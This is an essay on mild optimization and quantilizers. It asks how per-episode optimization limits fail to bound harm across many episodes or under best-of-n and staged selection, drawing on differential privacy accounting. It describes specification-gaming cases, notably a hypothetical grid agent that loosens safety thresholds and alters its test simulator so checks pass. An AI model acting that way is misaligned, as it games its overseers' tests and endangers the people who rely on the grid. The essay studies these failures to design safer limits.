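# Limiting how hard an AI system optimizes over its whole lifetime, not only within each episode

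## Mild optimization, base policies and privacy budgets

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. AI safety researchers want capable agents to optimize mildly because the goal a designer writes down almost always leaves out something the designer cares about. An agent that pushes such a goal to its limit can achieve it and still produce a result the designer considers bad. One way to make mild optimization precise is to choose a trusted or ordinary way of behaving, called the *base policy*, and limit how far the agent may depart from it.

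Designers usually define the cap on optimization for a single decision or a single episode, which is a bounded stretch of activity. But an agent may work through many episodes, and its notes, code and other effects can carry over from one to the next. Whether the cap should cover the agent's whole lifetime has received little attention. The most developed tools for answering that question come from differential privacy, a field in which researchers track how much a series of publications reveals about any one person.

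### Why designers fear a goal pushed to its extreme

*Mild optimization* (2025), a wiki entry, opens with the example of asking a very capable AI system to paint one car pink. The hope is that the system paints the car and stops, but a maximizer has no reason to stop. Even if its goal awards one point for at least one pink car and nothing for any more, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still beats one with a 0.999 chance, so painting a billion extra cars is worthwhile if it makes success even slightly more likely. Taylor et al. (2016) make the same point with an agent instructed to make only 1,000 paperclips, which uses all its resources to make sure of the count and rule out sensor faults.

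Real systems already do small versions of this. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists a boat-racing agent that circled to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race, and simulated walkers that evolved large legs and reached a high top speed by falling over. These cases did no harm, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that most recorded cases are benign, but argue that this changes as systems become more competent.

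Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for fewer outages and for code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent that acted at random could hardly do any of this, because it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

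Writing a better goal may be impractical. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed goal that stays safe when a fully capable agent pursues it must contain a prohibitive amount of information about what the designer wants. The designer has to specify safe outcomes, and then fallbacks for all the cases where those outcomes turn out to be unattainable. The conditions are strong. In the basic version, knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about how good any other is, and the extension to goals that generalize covers only an extreme case.

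*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same failure, in which a goal that increases with both the number of meals prepared and customer satisfaction can still reach its highest feasible value when customers are not satisfied at all. The paper allows an optimistic reading, in which such results prove only that catastrophic goals exist, not how likely anyone is to end up with one.

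A developer also cannot count on increasing optimization gradually and stopping just before it does damage. The central claim of *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, is that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization starts to do damage. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. If the paper is right, there is a fairly strong case for setting a limit on principle, before any damage appears.

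Mild optimization is one such limit. Taylor et al. want an agent that achieves its goals "pretty well, with pretty high probability", using plans that are clever but not maximally clever. Game developers do something similar when they reduce a chess program's search depth so that people can enjoy playing against it.

An older proposal is satisficing, which Herbert Simon described in the 1950s. A satisficing agent takes the first option that clears some threshold. This works if the agent considers easy options first. But if it is asked for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physics allows, or to build a second agent that maximizes paperclips. Both plans would clear the threshold, which excludes only plans that achieve too little. To exclude plans that go too far, a designer also needs some standard of what an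 ordinary plan looks like.

### Measuring departures from a base policy

The base policy is that standard. It is a probability distribution over actions, for instance how often a competent person would take each action in the same situation. To compare an agent with the base policy on a given action, we divide the agent's probability of taking it by the base policy's and take the natural logarithm. The result, called the *log-ratio*, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive when the agent is more likely to take the action.

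Here is an invented programming assistant with three ways of dealing with a bug:

| Action | Base policy | Agent | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the faulty line | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| Ask a colleague | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.39 |

The *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* is the average log-ratio, weighted by the agent's own probabilities, which gives 0.2 × (−0.92) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.39, or about 0.37. The *maximum divergence* is the largest log-ratio in the table, 1.39. Both are measured in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the maximum divergence is two bits. Each bit is a doubling, so the agent is four times as likely as the base policy to rewrite the module.

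These two measures can differ widely. Suppose the base policy takes some disastrous action once in a million decisions, while the agent takes it once in a hundred and otherwise behaves just as the base policy does. The expected harm from that action is then 10,000 times higher. The maximum divergence is ln 10,000, about 9.2 nats, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, because the agent still takes that action rarely.

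KL divergence is nonetheless a familiar tool in practice. As Marklund and colleagues note, developers often hold a language model close to its pretrained version during later reinforcement learning (training by reward). In their own model the agent chooses its behaviour to maximize

λ × (expected score on the written goal) − KL(agent ‖ base policy),

where λ stands for optimization pressure. A large λ lets the agent chase the score, and a small one keeps it near the base policy. They prove that however little information about the designer's wishes the goal may carry, there is some goal and some λ above zero with which the agent does better than the base policy, provided that the equally good-looking policies in the base sometimes differ in their actual results. They name this Goldilocks' Law. It is an existence result, and a designer who wanted to know the right λ for a particular system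 would not learn it from the theorem.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that limits the maximum divergence instead. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the base policy's actions by how well they serve the agent's goal, keeps the best fraction q (measured by base probability), and draws one at random. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer, though one that can only choose among actions the base policy might take. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists quantilizers among the ways to limit how strongly a system optimizes.

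The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Write B(a) for the base policy's probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. Outside the best fraction, Q(a) is zero. Inside it, the base probabilities add up to q, so the quantilizer multiplies each by 1/q to make them add up to one. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets a little less.) Hence, for every action,

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

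Now let c(a) be any cost that the written goal leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under B.

Nobody needs to know what c is for this to hold.

For example, a base policy might pick evenly among 1,000 plans, one of which secretly leads to a loss of $1 million, giving an expected loss of $1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks evenly among the 100 plans that look best. If the bad plan is one of them, its probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the expected loss rises tenfold to $10,000. If the bad plan ranks lower, the expected loss is zero. A maximizer that ranked the bad plan first would lose the full $1 million. The quantilizer's maximum divergence and KL divergence from the base policy are both ln 10, about 2.30 nats, because every plan it might choose has the same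 log-ratio. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced Taylor's work, gives the general bounds on expected cost as 10 times the base policy's for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

No other rule with the same cap scores higher on the written goal than a quantilizer. If no action may become more than ten times likelier than under the base policy, the agent does best by raising the top-ranked action to that limit, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one. The result is a 0.1-quantilizer. In the post *When to use quantilization*, Carey points out that the guarantee depends on the largest ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base policy's. The guarantee therefore needs a cap on maximum divergence, and the example of the rare disaster shows why a cap on KL divergence would not be enough.

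The bound is a multiple of the base policy's expected harm, so it is only reassuring if that harm is small. Taylor et al. see the main difficulty as finding a base policy whose top 1% will probably solve the task and whose ordinary samples are still safe. If the base policy is very unlikely to build a maximizer and hand it the work, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, which is an advantage over satisficing.

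The case for mild optimization also depends on the omitted part of the goal consisting mostly of harms. Carey proves that if the omitted part might be enormously good but can only be bad up to some limit, either imitation or outright maximizing has a better guarantee than anything in between. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation still has a guarantee.

In Carey's experiments with two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, quantilizers did better on the true objective than reinforcement learners that maximized the written goal. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the theory gave any guarantee. Part of the gap may come from the networks, which learned from a sample of human play and only approximated a true quantilizer.

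### Episodes, runs and resets

The guarantee covers one decision, and MIRI reported from the start that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The designer partly decides what counts as one decision. Carey treats a whole game as one decision by making the "action" a complete policy and scoring it on the total for the game. That game is an *episode*, a bounded stretch of activity after which a per-episode limit starts again from zero. A *run* is one execution of an episode, so a developer who starts the same task twenty times has twenty runs. A *reset* returns some part of the system to an earlier state between episodes.

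It matters which part of the agent is reset between episodes. For the agent that maintains the grid's software, we can treat each maintenance request as an episode. The agent's memory is whatever it can read back later, such as the conversation so far or a file of notes, and clearing the conversation leaves the file in place. Its weights are the numbers inside the neural network that training adjusts. If the developer trains it on records of finished requests, whatever worked in earlier episodes can shape the next one even when the memory is empty.

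The world is everything else, including the code the agent has changed and the emails it has sent. A developer can restore the world between episodes in a simulator, but nobody can restore a real grid. So the agent may start a request on Tuesday with the same weights it had on Monday and no memory of Monday, while a threshold loosened on Monday remains in effect on the grid.

### Why repeated questions use up a privacy budget

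Statistics offices face a similar problem of accumulation, since tables that are harmless one at a time may together expose a respondent. Differential privacy measures that exposure, and NIST, the US standards institute, reports that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used it. A randomized procedure for publishing results satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, every output is at most e^ε times as likely on one as on the other. Bailie (2026), in *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations*, gives the example of Taro, who dislikes potatoes and does not want her neighbour to find out from a national survey. With ε = ln 2, any published result is at most twice as likely given her true answer as given a false one, so the neighbour's confidence that she dislikes potatoes can at most double. *Privacy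 Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines the privacy loss of an output as the logarithm of that ratio, which has the same form as the log-ratio between an agent and its base policy. So ε caps a maximum divergence, here at 0.69 nats, or one bit. Unlike a quantilizer, which may drop an action altogether, differential privacy caps the ratio in both directions.

A second table from the same survey gives the neighbour more information. As Bailie explains, an office that has already used ln 2 on the first table must go above ln 2 in total to publish another. Whoever keeps the data therefore sets a *privacy budget*, the largest ε allowed for all the answers together. In the simplest scheme, which *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) describes, each query uses the same amount and the database stops answering when the budget runs out, so a budget of 1 allows ten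 queries at 0.1 each. (Composition theorems, the rules for adding up such losses, can give tighter totals.) The losses add up because every answer draws on the same records, so Taro regains no privacy if the analyst logs out and comes back the next morning.

A per-episode limit on an agent has no such running total. The 0.1-quantilizer may diverge from its base policy by the full 2.30 nats on Monday's request and by another 2.30 on Tuesday's, even when both requests concern the same grid. Because the limit resets after each episode, it bounds the divergence within each episode but not the total across them.

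## What a per-episode limit guarantees over many episodes

A per-episode limit doesn't cap the total harm over many episodes, and whether that matters depends on how the harm comes about. Some harms happen inside a single episode and add up, like breakages over a year of deliveries, and a per-episode limit works well against these. It works badly against harms that take several episodes to build, because none of those episodes does any damage alone.

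### Harm that adds up

Suppose an agent works through k episodes and acts as a q-quantilizer in each. Suppose also that, however the earlier episodes went, the base policy's expected harm in the next one is at most m. The guarantee for a single decision then caps the quantilizer's expected harm in that episode at m/q. Expected values add up whether or not the episodes are independent, so

expected lifetime harm under the quantilizer ≤ k × m/q.

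If the base policy would do exactly m of harm in each episode, the right-hand side is 1/q times the base policy's total lifetime harm, and this multiple does not grow with k.

If the earlier base policy has an expected hidden loss of $1,000 per episode, it loses an average of $10,000 over ten episodes, and a 0.1-quantilizer loses at most $100,000 on average. Over 1,000 episodes, the figures are $1 million and $10 million. A designer may well find $10 million too much, but can lower the bound by giving the agent less work or a larger q. The bound holds without any lifetime cap on divergence.

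The same reasoning covers a disaster that needs only one bad episode, because the probability that it ever happens is at most the sum of its probabilities in each episode. If the base policy causes the disaster in one episode out of a million, a 0.1-quantilizer causes it in at most one out of 100,000. The probability of the disaster happening within 1,000 episodes is then at most 1%.

The condition "however the earlier episodes went" is the hard one to meet. Carey's version of the guarantee assumes that the human demonstrations are adequate, meaning that their expected hidden loss is at most some fixed figure. Over a lifetime, this has to be true in every situation the agent reaches, including those the demonstrators hardly ever faced.

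Suppose the agent that maintains the grid's software has a base policy that loosens a safety threshold one time in a hundred on Monday. On Tuesday, the base policy's routine work does $10 of damage on average if the threshold is intact and $10,000 if it is loose, so its expected loss that day is about $110. A 0.1-quantilizer might loosen the threshold one time in ten on Monday, then do ten times the base policy's damage on Tuesday in either case. Its expected loss on Tuesday is about $10,090, which is 92 times the base policy's. The bound is still correct if we set m at $10,000, but someone who had only watched the base policy would probably have set m nearer $110.

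### Harm that needs several episodes to line up

Now suppose ten sensors protect the same power line, and the agent sets one sensor's threshold in each of ten requests. The base policy chooses a loose threshold one time in ten. One loose threshold does no harm, because the other nine sensors still trip. If all ten are loose, the next fault causes a $10 billion blackout. The base policy loosens all ten with probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, so its expected loss is $1.

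Loose thresholds cause fewer shutdowns, so they score best on the written goal. They make up exactly the best tenth of the base policy's choices, so a 0.1-quantilizer loosens all ten thresholds with probability 1. Its expected loss is therefore $10 billion.

The agent obeyed its limit in every episode, each time making a choice that the base policy makes one time in ten. A reviewer who checked any single request would have found the choice fairly ordinary.

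To get the general bound, consider a whole *history*, the record of everything the agent did and everything that happened in response. Its probability is a product of two kinds of factor, the probabilities of the agent's choices and the probabilities of the world's responses. The world responds to a given action in the same way whoever takes it, so the responses cancel when we divide the agent's probability for a history by the base policy's. What remains is one ratio per episode, and none of these is above 1/q. So for any harm that is never negative, however it depends on the whole history,

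expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q)^k × expected harm under the base policy.

With q = 0.1 and k = 10, the multiple is ten billion. The blackout example reaches this multiple exactly, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

Reaching it does take a coincidence, since the harmful option and the high-scoring option have to be the same in all ten episodes. If the score has nothing to do with the thresholds, the quantilizer loosens each one as often as the base policy does and the blackout is no likelier than before. Between these extremes the probability rises quickly:

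| Share of the quantilizer's choices that are loose | Probability that all ten are loose | Multiple of the base policy's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |
| 20% | about 1 in 10 million | 1,024 |
| 50% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 9.8 million |
| 100% | 1 | 10 billion |

Even if the link between the score and the harm is weak and only doubles the share of loose thresholds, it makes the blackout about a thousand times more likely.

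How much a quantilizer can raise the risk also depends on how many episodes must combine to cause harm. If any three loose thresholds out of ten were enough for a blackout, the base policy would cause one about 7% of the time, and the quantilizer could make it at most about 14 times as likely. Or suppose the episodes are independent and each possible harm depends on just two of them, as when two drugs from separate prescriptions interact. The bound is then (1/q)^2, or 100 for q = 0.1, even over thousands of episodes. The exponent reaches k only when a harm depends on every episode.

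### Ordinary steps and extraordinary results

An agent that takes a 99th-percentile action a hundred times in a row has followed a policy far more extreme than a 99th-percentile policy. The base policy does as well as a 99th-percentile policy one time in a hundred, but it matches a hundred 99th-percentile actions in a row with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200.

A 99th-percentile limit on each episode allows a much higher total score than the same limit on the whole lifetime. Suppose that under the base policy each episode's score independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total over 100 episodes then has a standard deviation of 10, and its 99th percentile is about 23. An agent at the 99th percentile in every episode scores about 2.33 each time, for a total of 233. That total is 23 standard deviations above the base policy's average, too far for it to appear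 in any number of base-policy lifetimes that anyone could observe.

A history that the base policy would almost never produce can still be a good one. A chess program could choose the better moves among those a particular club player might plausibly make, and soon beat that player without making any move the player would find strange. Someone who wants an AI system to cure a disease wants a result the base policy would almost never reach, so they want the effects of optimization to accumulate across episodes. But the guarantee is about harms nobody wrote down, and it offers very little reassurance about those when the base policy would produce the whole history only once in 10^200 lifetimes.

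Designers can avoid the accumulation by treating all ten maintenance requests as one decision, just as Carey treats a complete policy for a game as a single action. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks complete ten-request plans and draws one from the best tenth makes the blackout at most ten times likelier, or one in a billion. Ten separate quantilizers give the same lifetime guarantee only if their values of q multiply to 0.1. If the values are equal, each is about 0.79, so the agent discards only about the worst fifth of what the base policy might do in each request. This makes it much weaker than the original agent, which discarded the worst nine tenths each time.

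### How divergence adds up

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A history's ratio is the product of the ratios of the choices in it, so its log-ratio is the sum of theirs. When we average this over the histories that the agent actually produces, we get the *chain rule* for KL divergence:

lifetime KL = the sum, over all episodes, of the expected KL in that episode given the history so far.

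The condition "given the history so far" can make a large difference, because a system's divergence in one episode can depend on what it did in earlier ones. On the first bug, the programming assistant rewrites the module with probability 0.4, against the base policy's 0.1, and its KL divergence is 0.37 nats. Suppose that its divergence on the next bug is 1 nat if it rewrote the module and 0.2 nats if it did not. The expected divergence on the second bug is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 nats, and the total for both is 0.89 nats. An auditor who tested the second step only on histories from the base policy would use weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and get 0.28 nats. This is only about half the true figure because the base policy seldom rewrites the module, and the assistant diverges most after a rewrite.

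The maximum divergence over a whole lifetime is at most the sum of the maximum divergences of its episodes. Composition theorems can sometimes give a tighter bound. If no choice straddles the cut-off, a quantilizer's KL and maximum divergence over k episodes are both k × ln(1/q), which is 23.0 nats for ten episodes at q = 0.1.

Total divergence grows linearly with the number of episodes, but the multiple in the harm bound is the exponential of that total, so every further 2.30 nats makes the bound ten times larger. After 1,000 episodes at q = 0.1, the total is 2,303 nats whether the agent worked on one power grid or on 1,000 unrelated spreadsheets. With the spreadsheets, the harms only add up, so the true multiple is still ten. A lifetime cap on divergence would therefore stop some agents that are doing no more harm per episode than when they started. This is the best argument against applying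 a cap everywhere, and it means a designer has to judge which harms could plausibly combine.

### Taylor and Kosoy on repeated decisions

Taylor's original paper on quantilizers models repeated play as a sequence of independent games in which both the score and the hidden cost add up across games, which is the favourable case above. MIRI remarks that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games but doesn't say why. The (1/q)^k bound is a likely reason. MIRI also says they behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A long deployment may have both problems if routine choices early on have large effects later.

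Most real work falls between independent games and arbitrary patterns, because today's actions change the situation the agent faces tomorrow. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, an index of forum posts, lists an April 2018 extension to this setting by Vanessa Kosoy, called *quantilal control*. It uses a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which the world is always in one of a fixed set of states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

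Kosoy assumes that each state has a reward, which the agent knows, and a penalty, which it does not. The penalty is never negative, and the lifetime cost is a weighted average of the penalties of the states the agent passes through. Her version of cost independence is that the cost of being in a state does not depend on how the agent got there or what it does afterwards. The designer knows only that the base policy's expected penalty is at most 1. The agent maximizes its expected reward minus η times its worst-case expected penalty, where η sets how heavily harm counts.

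The worst case has a simple form. Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the agent spends 20% of its time there. If that state has a penalty of 100 and every other state has none, the base policy's average penalty is exactly 1, as the assumption allows, and the agent's is 20. The most damaging arrangement always puts the whole penalty on the state where this ratio is highest. So the agent in effect maximizes

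expected reward − η × (the largest ratio, over all states, of the agent's share of time to the base policy's).

This ratio is the exponential of a maximum divergence, but it compares shares of time spent in states rather than probabilities of whole histories. An agent might take an action from the base policy's top tenth a thousand times, which gives a log-ratio of 2,303 nats between the probabilities of whole histories, and still spend at most 20 times as long in any state as the base policy does. If harm depends on the state and adds up over time, the agent's expected penalty is then at most 20 times the base policy's, so the designer can use a lifetime limit that is far less restrictive than a cap on the divergence of whole histories.

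Kosoy also shows that such an agent is not much harder to compute than an ordinary maximizer. Computing its policy takes a number of steps polynomial in the size of the model. Like a maximizer, the agent can base each choice on the current state and the time alone, or on the state alone if it discounts later rewards at a constant rate, but it may have to choose at random, which a maximizer never needs to do. Its guaranteed value is never worse than the base policy's expected reward minus η, because imitating the base policy keeps every ratio at 1. If the base policy depends only on the current state, the guaranteed value also converges as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future.

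Whether the guarantee covers the blackout depends on what each state records. If a state records the settings of all ten sensors, the base policy almost never enters the state "all ten loose". An agent that spent any significant share of its time there would have a ratio in the billions, so it avoids that state unless η is tiny. If each state records only the sensor the agent is currently working on, the blackout depends on a combination of states and the guarantee does not cover it. Ten sensors with two settings each need only 1,024 states, but 300 sensors need about 2 × 10^90, which is too many for a calculation that is polynomial in the number of states to be practical. The agent also has to know the transition probabilities in advance, which nobody can supply for a real power grid.

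*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, gets a long-run guarantee in another way. Its agents see a reward that is wrong in some "corrupt" states, where the true reward may be zero. The quantilizing agent makes one random choice in its lifetime, picking a policy from those that score well across many states and then keeping to it. Suppose its 100 high-scoring states together bring an observed average reward of 0.8, and five of them are corrupt. Its true long-run average is then at least 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76.

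Everitt and colleagues note that the bound may be much weaker in general, because an agent typically spends only a small part of its time in high-reward states. The bound still rules out the worst possible outcome under weak assumptions, a guarantee that the paper's ordinary reinforcement learners lack. Carey describes the setting as ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to where it was, so a blackout that permanently destroys equipment would not fit.

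### Counting the total in bits

A 2021 post listed on LessWrong claims that a q-quantilizer scores about as well as an agent that picks the best strategy it can describe in log2(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1. If this is right, a lifetime total can be read as the length of a message. The total of 23 nats for ten episodes is 33 bits, or about four characters of plain text, and 1,000 episodes come to about 415 characters.

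The first half of the argument shows that the optimizer can match the quantilizer. Suppose we draw a long numbered list of strategies at random from the base policy, and the optimizer can output only a number from the list. About one strategy in ten belongs to the base policy's best tenth, so the optimizer usually finds one early in the list. To be 99% sure of finding one, it needs a list of 44 strategies, since 0.9^44 is just under 0.01, and picking one of 44 takes about 5.5 bits. The optimizer therefore needs the 3.3 bits plus a small allowance.

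Conversely, suppose the base policy gives a probability of at least 2^−n to every strategy that can be described in n bits. Then a quantilizer with q = 2^−n draws only strategies that score at least as well as the best of these.

Both halves are about the score, and a lifetime limit is meant to control hidden harm. As *when to use quantilization* points out, an agent that settles on one fixed action has no bound on its hidden loss, because the entire loss might lie in that action. An optimizer with a fixed list does settle on one action. The guarantee returns if somebody draws a fresh random list each time. An action can only win if it is on the list, and the probability of that is at most the number of entries times the action's base probability. With 44 entries the expected harm is therefore at most 44 times the base policy's, compared with ten times for the quantilizer. (Choosing the winner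 among finished runs works in much the same way.)

So the first half of the equivalence extends to safety, but with a looser multiple, and the looseness compounds over episodes. Over ten episodes the multiple is 44^10, about 2.7 × 10^16, compared with 10^10 for the quantilizer. The log-ratio is better for exact accounting.

The second half is much weaker because it makes an unrealistic assumption about the base policy. An instruction to start a program that makes as many paperclips as possible takes about 60 characters, or 480 bits, so an optimizer that may output any 480 bits can send it. If the base policy imitates careful people, the probability that it sends the instruction may be far below 2^−480, or zero, and in that case a quantilizer with q = 2^−480 will almost certainly not send it. The two agents match only if the optimizer has to use a code that gives longer names to actions the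 base policy takes less often. In the natural code of this kind, an action with base probability B(a) has a name of about log2(1/B(a)) bits.

A critic might still use the equivalence to argue that quantilizing is not enough to make an AI system safe, because it amounts to restricting the system's output, and that is not enough either. This argument applies to base policies under which every short program is fairly likely, since quantilizing amounts to the same restriction only for those. It has much less force when the base policy is a good imitation of careful people. With 33 bits in that base policy's code, an agent can select about one in ten billion of the histories that such people might produce. If the 33 bits were unrestricted output instead, the agent could type any four characters, including a command that starts a program already on the machine.

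## Selecting among finished runs

A developer can get strong optimization by running an agent many times and keeping the best result, even if the agent never departs from its base policy. Each run satisfies any per-episode limit, however strict, because it is an ordinary sample of the base policy's behaviour. But the result the developer keeps may be one that the policy would rarely produce in a single run.

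### Keeping the best of n runs

Suppose the agent that maintains the grid's software follows its base policy exactly and works in a simulator. The developer gives it the same request 1,000 times from the same starting state and deploys the version with the fewest simulated outages. On average, one run in 10,000 produces a version that switches off the protective shutdowns altogether, which gives it the best score. With a single run, the developer would have a 0.01% chance of deploying that version. With 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one produces it is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, and the developer deploys it whenever it appears. Selection therefore makes its deployment about 950 times more likely, even though the log-ratio between the agent and the base policy is zero in every run.

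The general bound for this *best-of-n* selection is the one that held for an optimizer choosing from a fresh random list, with runs in place of list entries. Writing B(y) for the base policy's probability of a result y,

probability that the developer keeps y ≤ n × B(y).

The number of runs, n, therefore corresponds to 1/q for a quantilizer. The expected harm that the kept result goes on to cause is at most n times that of a single base-policy result. Its maximum divergence is at most ln n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 runs.

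The KL divergence is a little smaller. To find it, give every possible result its rank u among the base policy's results, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single run's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The highest of n ranks lies below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so the winner's probability density at rank u is n × u^(n−1). The base policy's density is 1 everywhere, so this is also the ratio between them. Its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n. Hence

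KL of the kept result = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

This derivation assumes that two runs hardly ever give the same result. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which had often been quoted as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however many runs there are. The formula becomes accurate when even the most likely output has a probability far below 1/n². For 1,000 runs that means far below one in a million, which is plausible for long programs but not for yes-or-no answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the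 bound to the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence and has maximum divergence as its limit, where the bound is again ln n.

Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer can each increase expected harm by at most a factor of ten over ordinary sampling, but the quantilizer scores slightly higher. A draw from the top tenth beats an ordinary sample 95% of the time, while Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n does so at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 91% for n = 10. Best-of-n is easier to build, though, because it doesn't require working out where the top tenth begins.

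Optimization within runs and selection among them also combine. If each run is a q-quantilizer, a result is at most 1/q times as likely in one run as under the base policy. Selecting among n runs multiplies this by up to n, so the total factor is at most n/q. Twenty runs at q = 0.1 can reach a factor of 200, or 5.3 nats, although checking a single run would show at most 2.3 nats.

Adding up the divergence of all the runs doesn't capture the developer's selection among them. The sum over 1,000 base-policy runs is zero, even if the developer keeps only the best one. A lifetime budget would have to count that choice as an action too. Choosing at random among n finished runs would select the best with probability 1/n, whereas a developer who always picks the best selects it with probability 1, so the log-ratio is ln n. This is easy to count against the budget if somebody has recorded the number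 of runs, including any that the developer abandoned halfway because they were going badly.

### Selecting in stages

With a single round of selection, each further 2.3 nats of maximum divergence takes ten times as many runs, so a developer who wants a very extreme result will run out of computing time. Selecting in stages takes much less computing time.

When each run makes one edit to a program, a developer can make sixty different edits to the original program and keep the best. That edit is at most 60 times (4.1 nats) likelier than under the base policy. The developer could instead split the sixty runs into six stages of ten, keeping the best edit at each stage and building on it in the next. The final program then contains six winning edits, each up to ten times likelier than under the base policy, given the edits before it. The whole sequence can be up to 10^6 times (13.8 nats) likelier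 than if the base policy had made six edits in a row.

For a concrete case, take a program that needs six improvements in order, where the base policy finds the next improvement one time in ten:

| Method | Edits made | Probability of all six improvements | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 6 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| Best of 60 complete attempts | 360 | about 60 in a million | 60 |
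| Six stages of ten edits | 60 | 7.6% | about 76,000 |

Each stage succeeds if at least one of its ten edits does, which has probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The chance that all six stages succeed is 0.65^6, or about 7.6%. A developer who judged only complete attempts would need about 79,000 of them to have the same chance. As the right edits become rarer, the staged search's chance of success approaches a million times that of a single complete attempt.

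This only works if the developer can see progress along the way. If the program scored the same until all six improvements were in place, the early winners would in effect be random picks and staging would gain very little. But many harms do come with visible progress on the written goal. In the blackout example, every loose threshold means fewer shutdowns. Suppose the developer tries each of the ten maintenance requests ten times in the simulator and always builds on the version with the fewest shutdowns. An agent that follows its base policy exactly then ends up with all ten thresholds loose about 1.4% of the time, compared with one time in ten billion without selection. This agent does no optimizing of its own, unlike the quantilizer that made the blackout likely in the previous section.

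If the runs are also q-quantilizers, the bound for s stages of n runs each is (n/q)^s. For six stages of ten runs each at q = 0.1, the bound is 10^12.

Staged selection can happen without special software, and often without anyone intending it. A programmer who starts Tuesday's work from whichever of Monday's attempts looked best has completed one stage. An agent that leaves later runs notes on what worked, or a training process that keeps the more successful learners, can produce a similar effect without anyone choosing.

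### What the discarded runs leave behind

Selection determines which result the developer uses, but it can't undo what the other runs did. This hardly matters in a simulator, but if the runs take place in the real world, the discarded runs have still sent emails and changed settings on the grid.

For example, if each base-policy run does $1,000 of damage on average during the run, twenty separate runs do $20,000 on average. This total is the same whether the developer keeps the best run or a random one, because the damage happens before the choice. The best-of-n bound applies instead to the harm that the kept result causes later. The factor n appears in both the total and the bound, in the total because n runs take place and in the bound because a bad result has n chances to appear and be chosen.

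An inspector who looks only at the winning run will miss the damage done by the other nineteen. In a staged search, the choice of run also affects the damage done during later runs, because they start from a situation selected earlier.

### Search systems built on selection

Engineers build this kind of search on purpose, and for good reasons. An early system was Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user supplies a simple starting program and a second program that scores candidates. FunSearch then repeats a loop:

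1. It puts two earlier programs into a prompt, favouring high scorers, and asks a language model to write a better version.
2. It runs the new program, scores it, and throws it away if it fails or takes too long.
3. It stores the rest in a database, from which it draws the programs for later prompts.

FunSearch divides its database of programs into several populations, called islands. Every so often it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of one of the best programs from the surviving islands.

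The language model's weights never change, so if we take the model as the base policy, every call follows it exactly, given the prompt. The optimization comes from choosing which programs go into the next prompt.

The cap set problem asks for the largest set of points on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. With around a million samples, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that only 4 of 140 experiments reached 512, so the researchers also selected among whole searches.

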